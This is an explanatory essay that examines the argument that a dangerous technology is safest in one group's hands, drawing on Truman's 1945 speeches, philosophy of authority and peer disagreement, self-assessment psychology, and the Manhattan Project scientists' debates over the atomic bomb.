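# Moral self-trust and claims to exclusive control of dangerous technology

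## What is claimed when a group says a dangerous technology is safest in its hands

On 27 October 1945, eleven weeks after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman told a crowd in New York's Central Park that the United States regarded its possession of the atomic bomb as "a sacred trust". He said that it threatened no nation, that the world had watched America in two great wars, and that "because of our love of peace" thoughtful people knew the trust "will not be violated". Time, which printed the passage, wrote that he said little new that day. In August, *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* (Truman, 1945) had already called on Americans to become "trustees of this new force".

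Governments, laboratories and companies have each argued that they should build or hold a technology that could cause a catastrophe because they will decide more wisely than others would. This superior-judgement claim rests on moral self-trust, which means treating one's own moral judgement and motives as good enough to act on without someone else's confirmation. Most moral self-trust is ordinary, as when a person hands in a lost wallet without first asking a neighbour whether that is right. It becomes contentious when a mistake could kill a great many people who had no part in the decision.

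### The argument in five steps

People who make the superior-judgement claim rarely lay out their reasoning in full. Written out, with "we" standing for whichever group is speaking, it goes like this:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it or holds it first will shape what follows.
3. Our judgement and motives are better than those of the likely alternatives.
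4. We will keep that judgement and those motives under pressure.
5. Therefore we may build the technology, and may keep it from others.

Truman's August broadcast contains most of this. He said that America's enemies had been searching for the bomb, and that it would have been a disaster for all civilization if they had found it first. It had come "to us, instead of to our enemies", and the three governments that knew how to make it (the American, British and Canadian) would not reveal the secret until there was a way to control it. On premise 4, he offered only a prayer for guidance in August and did not make the promise until October.

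Speakers often leave some of the premises unstated. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays that the heads of rival AI companies published in the autumn of 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On Barkett's reading, both men present the arrival of very powerful AI as the next stage of history rather than as something particular firms and investors chose to pay for. Both also make their own firms look indispensable to a good outcome without saying so outright. Neither essay mentions competitors or revenue, and "we" shifts from meaning humanity to meaning the firm.

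This is one scholar's close reading of two texts, and Barkett grants that someone with a business background could reasonably see them as ordinary signalling to investors and regulators. Still, it helps to distinguish being necessary for AI to arrive from being necessary for it to go well. If AI is coming regardless, a single firm could only be necessary in the second sense, which is a strong form of premise 3 and needs its own evidence.

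### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

Premise 1 is a forecast about other people. The evidence for it is the kind intelligence agencies collect: who has the materials, money and trained staff, and how much of the science is public. Evidence that others know how a technology works is weaker than it looks as evidence that they will soon have it. In his message to Congress of 3 October 1945, Truman said scientists agreed almost unanimously that the essential theory behind the bomb was already common knowledge and that foreign research could eventually catch up, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. But he also spoke in that message of an enormous investment and two vast industrial plants in Washington and Tennessee (Truman Library, 1945), and a rival could understand the theory without having anything comparable.

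Premise 1 is about what rivals would do if the group stayed out, but most evidence about rivals comes from a time when the group is already building the technology. Some rivals may be building it only because the group is.

Premise 2 depends on how long a lead lasts and what its holder can do with it. If the second builder has the same powers a year later and nothing has changed in between, it mattered little who came first. Truman seems to have seen this. Since others could catch up, he placed the hope of civilisation in international arrangements, and warned that the alternative might be a desperate arms race. On that view, a lead is worth having for what its holder can settle before it runs out. Evidence for premise 1 also weakens the conclusion, because the more certain it is that others can build the technology, the less time anyone has to keep it from them.

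The natural evidence for premise 3 is what the group did when it held power before, what its members stand to gain, and whether it has ever admitted a serious mistake. Its own account of its motives is weak evidence, because its rivals would give much the same account of theirs. In 1945, for example, Time magazine remarked that the Russians could state their military policy in Truman's terms by changing the name of the region they meant to defend.

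Skill at building a dangerous technology is also weak evidence that a group can be trusted with it. The philosopher David Estlund made a related point in the online journal Cato Unbound in 2006, in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan over whether people who know more should have more political power. He argued that highly educated people may share other traits that narrow their moral vision. Researchers now know to correct for some of these traits, such as race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund worries about the ones nobody has thought of yet. A team of physicists or engineers is a much narrower selection of people than the college-educated, so the worry applies more strongly to them.

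Premise 4 is about the future, so the sincerity of the group's present members cannot settle it. Truman was promising on behalf of presidents not yet elected. The useful evidence concerns rules, money and succession: what happened the last time keeping a commitment was to the group's disadvantage, who can remove its leaders, and who gets the technology if the group goes bankrupt or loses an election. A group can do well on premise 3 and badly on premise 4, and outsiders may find that out only once the technology exists.

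### Three versions of "better judgement"

Premise 3 is vague about what the group's judgement is better than. A speaker could mean any of these:

- better than the worst rival;
- better than every rival;
- good enough in absolute terms, so that it would be right to trust the group with the technology even if it had no rivals at all.

Suppose a school party is stuck at the top of a mountain road at night, and three people offer to drive the bus down. Ann is drunk, and her chance of a serious crash is one in five. Ben is half asleep, and his is one in twenty. Carla is careful but has never driven a bus, and hers is one in a hundred. The parents would accept perhaps one in a hundred thousand. Ben can truthfully say that he is safer than Ann, but he is less safe than Carla, and his risk is far higher than the parents would accept. If Carla withdraws her offer, Ben becomes the safest driver available,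 though his chance of a crash is still one in twenty.

Ben can reply that if the children must come down tonight, and Ann will drive unless he does, they are better off with him. This reply rules out waiting until morning, and premise 1 plays the same role in the argument about technology. The reply therefore depends heavily on whether waiting really is impossible, and if Ben would like to drive, he has a motive for thinking that it is.

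His reply also assumes there is only one bus. Two groups can build the same weapon, exposing the public to both risks at once. If Ann drives a second bus, the chance of at least one crash is 24 per cent (treating the two risks as independent), compared with 20 per cent if only Ann drives. Ben's being a better driver helps only if his driving keeps Ann off the road or makes her more careful. This is one reason people who start by defending their right to build a technology so often go on to defend keeping it from others.

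### Permission to build and permission to exclude

A group has exclusive control of a technology when it can develop or use it while secrecy, law, ownership or a technical lead keeps others from doing so. In step 5 of the argument, the group claims a right to that control and treats two separate permissions as one.

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) supplied the vocabulary for separating them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), a person has a *privilege* to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it. She has a *claim* that someone else act, or refrain from acting, if and only if that person has a duty to her to do so. Anyone walking on a beach has a privilege to pick up a shell, but nobody has a duty to stand aside for anyone else. The owner of a computer has both a privilege to use it and a claim against everyone else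 that they leave it alone.

Permission to build a dangerous technology is a privilege, meaning that the group has no duty to refrain from building it. Even this privilege needs an argument, because the technology can kill bystanders, and owning a computer does not give someone the privilege of using it as a weapon. But even if the group has the privilege, it does not follow that anyone else has a duty to refrain from building.

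The permission a group needs to exclude others depends on how it excludes them. A laboratory that locks its notes in a safe needs only a second privilege, the absence of a duty to share them. A state that forbids the research or sabotages a plant abroad needs much more. It has to explain why it may use force, and if it says that others had a duty to stay out, it has to explain where that duty came from. Hohfeld calls the ability to change other people's duties a *power*. A ship's captain uses one when she orders a sailor to scrub the deck, and she has it because of her office, regardless of how well she understands the work.

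The two permissions also require different versions of premise 3. To justify building the technology, a group may only need to be better than its worst rival, provided that premise 1 holds and its own work displaces that rival's. To justify keeping the technology from everyone else on grounds of judgement, it must be better than everyone it excludes. Truman's comparison in August 1945 was with Germany and Japan. By October both had surrendered, and American secrecy was excluding the Soviet Union, the neutral states and most of the wartime allies, which his comparison had not covered. He also argued that the bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world", but that is a reason for having few holders, not for the United States to be one of them.

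### Being right and having the right to decide

Authority is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others, as distinct from the ability to decide well. The two are easy to confuse because English uses the same word for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical from practical authority. A doctor's diagnosis gives her patient a reason to believe something, whereas a practical authority issues directives that give people a reason to act. Philosophers mostly discuss practical authority as something that states exercise by giving orders. But if an accident at a laboratory could destroy the town next door, the laboratory's directors have made a decision for the people who live there without giving them any orders. The definition therefore has to cover endangering others as well as binding them.

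Philosophers have long disputed how anyone comes to have authority. Consent theorists hold that every person has a right not to have others impose duties on them, and only that person's consent can waive it. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought that a state generally has authority so long as it secures enough peace and public benefit. A group with excellent judgement might do very well by Hume's standard but fail the consent theorists' standard completely.

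Estlund calls the step from knowing best to ruling the "expert/boss fallacy." "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound. If being right were enough, we could decide whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether they were correct, and Catholics with enough power would only need to convince themselves. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only where a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. In a later post there, *On Bosses* (2006), he added that his question was not rhetorical and may have a satisfactory answer in some cases.

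Other philosophers have looked elsewhere for the missing premise. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's test does not block every case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, but still concludes that greater expertise does not necessarily warrant greater authority. The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for cases where the rulers also claim special virtue. *Authority and Expertise* offers a more practical condition. An expert's authority makes sense as a remedy for other people's unreliability, so it fails if a policy of obeying the expert leaves them with very similar problems, as it would if they were as bad at picking experts as at judging the matter itself.

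A superior-judgement claim therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the group is right about itself. This concerns premises 3 and 4, and evidence of conduct, incentives and institutions bears on it. The second is whether being right would entitle the group to decide. More evidence of good character cannot answer this question, because good character is already assumed. Evidence of poor judgement does not settle it either, because an elected government may judge badly and still have the authority to decide.

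## Experiments and arguments on trusting one's own moral judgement

Nobody can show, without circular reasoning, that their faculties as a whole are reliable, because every check uses at least one of them. A man who doubts his memory can look up a date in his diary, but then he is trusting his eyes, and he trusts his memory again when he recognises the handwriting. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, thinks such checks are still worth making, because many beliefs fail them.

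A group judging its own fitness to hold a dangerous technology is in the same position, because it has to use its own idea of fitness and its own reading of its record.

### Why some self-trust is unavoidable

Philosophers have tried to justify trust in human reasoning without arguing in a circle. Descartes argued that a perfect God would not let people go wrong about what they perceive clearly, but he had to rely on clear perception to prove that God exists. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), argues that more recent attempts fail in the same way. Donald Davidson, for example, held that beliefs could not be mostly false, because in the simplest cases beliefs must be about whatever causes them. He needed intricate arguments to defend this, and someone who doubts human reasoning can doubt those too.

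Zagzebski concludes that people need self-trust, by which she means as much confidence in their faculties as they would have if the missing proof that they are reliable existed. She extends this to many emotions, including admiration and indignation, but not jealousy. She says that people tend to feel too much fear or anger, but that the emotion can still be the right one in exaggerated form. A government could likewise be right that a rival is dangerous but fear it too much.

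In *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, the Oxford philosopher Lizzie Fricker (2014) finds in Foley an implicit argument that people may trust their own faculties even though nothing can prove this trust right. People cannot form beliefs without using their faculties, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so using them is allowed. A responsible person then reflects on her beliefs and rejects those that do not survive reflection. Foley thinks this is the best anyone can do, although a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer, could do it equally well. Fricker complains that he worries too little about what happens if reflection turns up reasons for doubt.

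This defence covers only what people cannot avoid. A government has to use its own judgement about a new weapon, but it need not act on that judgement alone, because it can first ask an ally or its own legislature. The argument from necessity therefore does not support moral self-trust, which involves relying on one's own judgement without such confirmation.

### From trust in oneself to trust in others

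Foley, Zagzebski and Keith Lehrer have each argued that anyone who trusts their own faculties must, to be consistent, place some trust in other people's. Foley's reason is that people get most of their beliefs from others, so they could hardly be reliable unless the others were. Zagzebski doubts this reasoning, because a person could be reliable even if their neighbours were not, provided the neighbours passed on only the truer part of what they believe.

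Her own reason is that other people have the same kinds of faculties as she does. She learns this by using her own, and she has no grounds for thinking that hers are better overall. She argues that people who accept all this but still rely only on themselves reject many good sources of truth only because those sources belong to others, so they must care more about their own faculties than about the truth.

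Fricker rejects any general requirement to trust other people. She thinks people learn who is trustworthy, and on what subjects, by observation, much as they learn about anything else, and that comparing others with themselves plays little part in this.

Whether Zagzebski or Fricker is right, a group judging its rivals has to look at how they have behaved, and it may not trust them less merely because they are other people. On Zagzebski's account, the rivals start with some trust, which evidence can take away, whereas on Fricker's they start with none and evidence can supply it.

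### When equals disagree

Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Philosophers disagree about how far a person should change her mind when a peer reaches a different answer.

David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a restaurant bill with four friends. He works out in his head that each share is $43, but a friend who has been right just as often in the past gets $45. Neither of them is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks he should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

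Christensen argues against saying that both answers are reasonable and leaving it there, an attitude that Adam Elga, who also defends giving weight to peers, called "live-and-let-live". He imagines two doctors who have examined the same gravely ill patient. One is 65 per cent confident in theory A and 35 per cent in theory B, while the other has the figures reversed. Each theory calls for a different treatment, and the one for theory A is excruciating. The first doctor cannot decently say that his colleague's view is as well supported as his own and still choose the painful treatment because he happens to hold his. He must either think that she has weighed the evidence less well or move towards her opinion.

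Foley allows a person to stand firm more often. He thinks a stranger's opinion deserves some credit by default but loses that credit when it conflicts with one's own, because the stranger then looks unreliable. Defenders of equal weight object to this reasoning. Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results, and whenever they disagree, one of them is 70 per cent confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will conclude that she got about seventy right and her friend about thirty. She will then believe she is the better judge, although she has learned only how often they disagree.

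Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that the equal weight view leaves the original evidence with no bearing on what peers should believe once they know each other's opinions. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and her peer gives it 0.2. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, even if the evidence clearly favoured one of them. The view can also go wrong when peers nearly agree. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but both people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, it is then reasonable for both to settle on 0.8.

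Kelly thinks that even someone who is right should take the other person's disagreement into account. He describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom call it unsound. She should become less certain, because she is fallible and cannot simply see that this is not one of her mistakes. Kelly compares her to a drunk person, who may reason perfectly well on a given evening but should still be less sure of her conclusions because she knows drunk people make more mistakes. Both cases involve what Kelly calls higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has handled the rest of the evidence. He thinks it should be weighed together with the original evidence, and that it counts for more as the number of dissenting peers grows.

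His position seems the most useful for disputes about dangerous technology, where there is usually a track record to examine. It gives a group with a better record some justification for its confidence, but still requires the group to take disagreement into account.

### Two groups that each think the other reckless

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, are developing the same dangerous technology. Each is 80 per cent sure that it is the more careful of the two so, in Kelly's terms, North gives the statement "North is more careful" a probability of 0.8 and South gives it 0.2. If they treated each other as peers and gave both opinions equal weight, each would settle on 0.5. On Kelly's view, the laboratories' accident logs matter as well. If the logs strongly favour North, North should lower its probability but stay above 0.5, and South should raise its own by a good deal more.

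But North has probably never seen South's logs. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which discusses the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's work on disagreement, contrasts textbook cases, where two peers have shared all their evidence, with everyday ones, where people have shared only some of it and can't easily tell who is a peer. Rivals who keep secrets from each other are far from the textbook case. North knows its own good intentions and the accidents it narrowly prevented, but it may know only about the accidents at South that newspapers reported.

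North may also deny that South is a peer, provided its grounds don't depend on the matter in dispute. South's string of leaks would be one such ground. But the disputed question is usually connected to many others. If North thinks secrecy makes the technology safe and South thinks openness does, each will take the other's view as a sign of poor judgement and will find its peers mostly among those who already agree with it. Defenders of equal weight accept this consequence for questions such as abortion, where it spares people from suspending judgement on everything controversial. But this approach cannot settle who may hold a weapon, because each side would keep the answer it started with.

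The laboratories are also judging themselves. In his paper, Christensen describes a friend who is convinced that her child is the best violinist in the school. He has heard the child play many times and thinks this much less likely. He sees little reason to change his mind, partly because people are known to be biased about their children. Both laboratories are in the parent's position, and so are rival AI companies that call each other reckless. An outsider should give little weight to what any of them says about its own carefulness and should ask to see the logs.

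### Ten groups that each believe they are the most careful

Suppose ten groups are working on a technology and each believes it is the most careful of the ten. At most one of them is right, so an outsider who knew only that a group held this belief would have no reason to put its chance of being right above one in ten.

To justify trusting its own judgement over its rivals', a group in the example needs evidence that the rivals lack. It will want to point out that it has discussed the dangers at length, hired people who care about safety, and turned down profitable work. These reasons do not distinguish it from the other nine groups if those groups can say the same.

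It also needs quite a lot of it. Imagine that the most careful group has a 90 per cent chance of getting through five years without a serious accident, and that each of the others has a 30 per cent chance. Our group has had no accident. Its chance of being the most careful rises from 10 per cent to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25,

which is one in four. (This assumes that the outsider knows only this one group's record and thought all ten equally likely at the start.) To reach even odds, the clean record would have to be nine times as likely for the most careful group as for any other.

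The believers could have reached this position honestly. All ten may have started from the same good intentions and compared them with what they could see of the others. If a single group can release the technology, the result is still bad for everyone else, because the group that releases it is likely to be one that overrated its own judgement. This is close to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful act tends to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can do it alone.

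The one-in-ten limit in the example applies only to the claim to be better than everyone else, which a group needs to justify exclusive control by its judgement. As many as nine of the ten groups could truthfully make a weaker claim, such as being more careful than the worst group or better than average. For example, nine groups are better than average if they have one accident each and the tenth has eleven, since the average is then two.

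### Experiments on moral self-assessment

Psychologists have found that people tend to think well of themselves. When Cross surveyed college professors in 1977, 94 per cent thought that their work was above average. As with the ten groups, this is possible only if a small number of dreadful professors drag the average down. Christensen says that if he reads a study showing that professors vastly overrate their teaching, he should become less confident that he is a brilliant teacher. He has learned that people in his position tend to misjudge their lectures, though nothing new about his own. Experiments on moral self-assessment are the same sort of higher-order evidence for a group that makes the superior-judgement claim.

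People typically expect to behave more generously and selflessly than their peers. In *Feeling "holier than thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked whether this is because people think too highly of themselves or too little of everyone else. According to a 2014 article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, researchers asked people whether they would give to charity, cooperate with another person in an experiment or vote in a coming election, and how likely their peers were to do the same. People consistently said that they were much more likely than their peers to do the decent thing, but their forecasts about their peers were more accurate than their forecasts about themselves. The article concludes that people are much better at social psychology than at self-psychology.

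So people were wrong mainly about themselves. This bears on premise 4, that the group's judgement and motives will hold up under pressure. If a company predicts that its rivals will cut corners once money runs short, it may well be right, and the prediction is probably also a better guide to the company's own behaviour than anything in its statement of values.

Part of the gap between how people see themselves and how they see others may be reasonable. Someone who rates her own honesty at 8 out of 10 has good information about herself and much less about other people. Her own score is some evidence about them, but she should not assume that everyone matches it, so she might put the average person at 7. If she puts the average at 5, she needs a reason for the additional two-point difference, which she may not have.

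Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay tried to separate these two parts in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017). They found that feelings of moral superiority had a substantial irrational component, larger than in the other areas of self-assessment they studied, and that virtually everyone irrationally inflated their own moral qualities. Almost all participants considered themselves good people, but they did not take this into account when they rated the average person. Irrational self-enhancement went with higher self-esteem in the other areas but not in the moral one, which Tappin and McKay say raises questions about what purpose the illusion serves.

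They also point out that a favourable view of oneself may not match one's conduct, and that people have much freedom to decide what counts as moral, which may explain some of the disagreement. In three studies reported in *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995), people tended to describe success in self-flattering ways only when they were under pressure to protect their self-esteem. In four experiments on driving, participants expected others to rate them as worse drivers than they rated themselves, apparently because they had their own idea of good driving. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked about a less ambiguous skill.

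"Careful" is at least as ambiguous as "good driver". One group may mean that it works slowly, another that it guards its secrets, and a third that it publishes its mistakes. Each may be the most careful by its own standard, so all ten groups in the example could be sincere and well informed about themselves. Comparing them requires a common standard, which should be chosen by someone outside the ten groups.

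Not all the evidence suggests that people overrate themselves. Don Moore and Deborah Small (2007) report that people believe they are above average at easy tasks and below average at difficult ones. Controlling a weapon that could destroy cities is difficult, so on this evidence we would expect governments to be modest about their ability to do it. If they are not, it may be because they compare themselves with others on something that feels easy. In his Central Park speech, Truman relied on the country's love of peace, which most people would credit themselves with, rather than on any skill at running an arsenal.

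Moore and Small also found that accurate information about one's own performance makes these errors worse, while accurate information about other people's reduces them. Secrecy between rivals creates the conditions that make the errors worse, since each group knows its own work in detail and has little reliable information about anyone else's.

Psychologists have also argued that people readily notice bias in others but deny it in themselves. If so, warning a group about these findings may not help much, because its members can accept them all and assume they describe only their rivals.

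It is unclear how far these results apply to governments and companies. The people in these experiments mostly answered as individuals, and their answers had few consequences for them. A government or a large company decides through committees and advisers, who might correct for one person's vanity or might spend years assuring each other that they are the responsible ones. The studies do not show which is more common. A general tendency also cannot show that a particular group is wrong about itself, since some professors are above average and one of the ten groups may really be the most careful.

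### Whether a good self-image changes conduct

A group might argue that thinking of itself as decent helps it behave decently, while a critic might argue that it makes the group complacent. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reviews earlier experiments on this question, which have conflicting results.

One study measured how morally superior people felt and then had them play two games with money. In a trust game, a player decides how much to give a stranger, who can return some of it or keep it all. In a dictator game, a player divides a sum with someone who has no say. Feelings of superiority were unrelated to behaviour in either game. Other studies found a beneficial effect. People who came to feel superior by criticising another person behaved more morally in later tasks, and people told they had done better than average at a task were more willing to help with an unrelated one.

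This gives a little support to the group and none to the critic. But the tasks were short and gave no one lasting control. Even the dictator game, which gives one player complete power over the money, is over in minutes. A government with the only atomic bombs might hold that position for years, with no way for others to take that power away, and we can't learn from these games what that does to people.

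The same review describes a less attractive response. When other people's conduct threatens someone's sense of being better than them, that person may disparage their morality to restore it. A group that sees itself as the responsible one could react this way to a rival with a better safety record, becoming surer that the rival is reckless when it has the most reason to doubt it.

According to the paper's subtitle, moral superiority and moral identity "are about better appearances". If so, a group's good opinion of itself will restrain it mostly where others can see what it does, and much less in secret work.

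## The Manhattan Project and the argument that someone worse would build it

Few people doubt that Adolf Hitler would have been a worse owner of the atomic bomb than Franklin Roosevelt. The physicists who urged their governments to build it could therefore take premise 3 almost for granted, so long as it meant only that "we" are better than the worst rival. Premise 1 was the weak point of their case because it depended on what a small number of scientists in Germany were doing, and the Allies knew very little about that when the American programme, the Manhattan Project, began.

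### How fear of a German bomb started the work

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. His evidence about Germany, given in the last paragraph, was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. This evidence would fit research into nuclear power as well as it would fit a bomb programme.

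In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, told the British government that they had no information that anyone else had thought of the bomb, and that quite possibly nobody in Germany had. But they warned that the theory had been published and that a plant for separating the explosive kind of uranium could be too small to attract attention. They argued that no shelter would protect a city, so the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use a similar one. Making it would take months at best, so Britain had to start before it knew whether Germany had. They recommended this even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb, which they thought might be unsuitable for the country because it would probably kill many civilians. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) credits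 them with setting off the British programme, which later merged with the American one.

Their argument required only a fair chance that Germany was working on a bomb. That made it reasonable in 1940, when better evidence was hard to get. It also meant that failing to find a German bomb project would not be enough reason to stop the British one.

Fear of a German bomb peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein on his blog Nuclear Secrecy. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence on Germany and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but he points out that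 it also served Compton's wish to speed up the American programme. At about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be worth pursuing during the war.

### When the Allies found out

British intelligence had much better sources in Germany than the Americans did, including a spy at a scientific publisher. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. They could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist still in Germany, too easily for someone working on a secret bomb, and they saw no sign of the industrial plant that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely but could not accept this as final while there were definite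 possibilities to the contrary.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed some of the same people in June, he described the race in the past tense. Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of a mission that followed the invading troops to seize German laboratories and papers. In November he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He and Groves were not certain until the spring of 1945.

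Wellerstein concludes that the Allies' confidence grew gradually and that no single date marks when they "knew". Preston (2017) puts more weight on the remaining doubt, and writes that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. The two accounts differ less about the evidence than about how sure someone must be to count as knowing.

Groves required very strong evidence before he would reconsider the project. The possibility of a German bomb had been enough to start work in 1940, but in 1944 he did not reconsider it despite a strong probability that there was no such bomb. One can defend this, since the Allies might have lost London if he was wrong. But by his standard, almost nothing short of occupying Germany could have ended the race.

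The Allies' own project also gave them some evidence about Germany's. *A Momentous Rush to Judgment* (DeSantis, 1985) puts the Manhattan Project at about 150,000 employees and $2 billion. A reader of Wellerstein's blog suggested, and Wellerstein agreed, that as the American project grew, it became harder to believe that Germany could afford one like it. Germany would also have had trouble hiding a project of that size.

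### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, drew the same conclusion at the time. In *Rotblat Account* (an extract from his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*), he explains that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, his fear that the Germans would be first was groundless. He had joined only to deter Germany from using a bomb. In a passage of the essay that Miller (2005) reproduces, he recalls convincing himself that only the threat of retaliation could do this, and says he never envisaged using a bomb, even against the Germans.

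In March 1944 Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but the remark shocked him because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day on the Allied side. The physicist Niels Bohr also told him that he feared an arms race between East and West. Rotblat still stayed on the project for most of the year because, as he explained in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to the bomb.

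Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier in which agents accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations. The chief conceded the dossier was worthless but ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat instead told people he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

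Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. His motives may have been more mixed, since Wellerstein notes that a biographer, Andrew Brown, has discussed other factors in his departure.

Rotblat asked colleagues, before he left and long afterwards, why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and that they would work to prevent its use again once there was peace. A third group agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists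 had no moral scruples and were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

This is one man's account, published four decades later, and those who stayed might have described their reasons more kindly. But the physicist Richard Feynman was not much kinder about himself in *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk. He remembered finding his colleague Robert Wilson moping after the first test while everyone else celebrated. Feynman said that he and the others had started for a good reason, and then the work became a pleasure and an excitement, "and you stop thinking, you know; you just stop."

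### Three documents from the summer of 1945

The main task of the scientists in Chicago had been to show that a chain reaction and the production of plutonium were possible. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that more time to think and distance from the work at the other sites allowed them to have second thoughts.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) presented the Chicago committee's view to Stimson on 11 June. It argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the underlying facts, and that an arms race would follow unless governments agreed on effective international control. It therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan and favoured demonstrating the bomb first. The committee members did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but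 thought they could not discuss the future of their field without discussing policy.

The Scientific Panel reported five days later. Its members were four senior physicists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had already recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. In its report, reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, the panel advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before the bomb was used. Its members wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They ended by saying that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power had raised.

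That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the recommendation. The physicists could judge whether a test bomb might fail, or how many bombs would be ready by August. But whether a demonstration would persuade the Japanese government to surrender was a political question, on which they had just said they had no special competence. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, later mixed technical and political objections in the same way. DeSantis reports that he worried there would be only two bombs and that one might be a dud, but that he also asked whom the Japanese would send to watch, and what Truman would tell Americans if Japan argued over the explosion for months.

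*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. It was signed on 17 July by 69 people and Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped persuade Einstein to write to Roosevelt. Szilard's first draft, which opposed any use of the bomb at that stage of the war, had won 59 signatures, and he softened it to gain wider support. In a covering letter, he wrote that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He thought arguments from expediency could go either way and would need a thorough study of the situation after the war.

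All three groups therefore recognised limits to their expertise but responded differently. The Franck committee gave political advice because it thought the physics had political consequences that officials were missing. The panel disclaimed political competence and supported the policy that officials already preferred. Szilard set the strategic questions aside and relied on moral judgement, which doesn't require training in physics.

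DeSantis writes that Groves blocked the petition on the grounds that the scientists had already been able to give their views through the panel. So the panel ended up speaking for all the project's scientists on matters where its members had claimed no competence. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum that reproduces Szilard's text.

Compton also had Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. On 12 July, four days before the first test, 150 of them chose between five options. Compton and Daniels later published the results in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

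| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
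| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

DeSantis adds the second and third rows and reports that 72 per cent favoured a test demonstration. But a "military demonstration in Japan" could well have meant dropping the bomb on a Japanese military target. If the 69 scientists who chose that option read it that way, 61 per cent of those polled accepted some military use at the outset. The poll does show that few wanted immediate full use and even fewer wanted no use at all.

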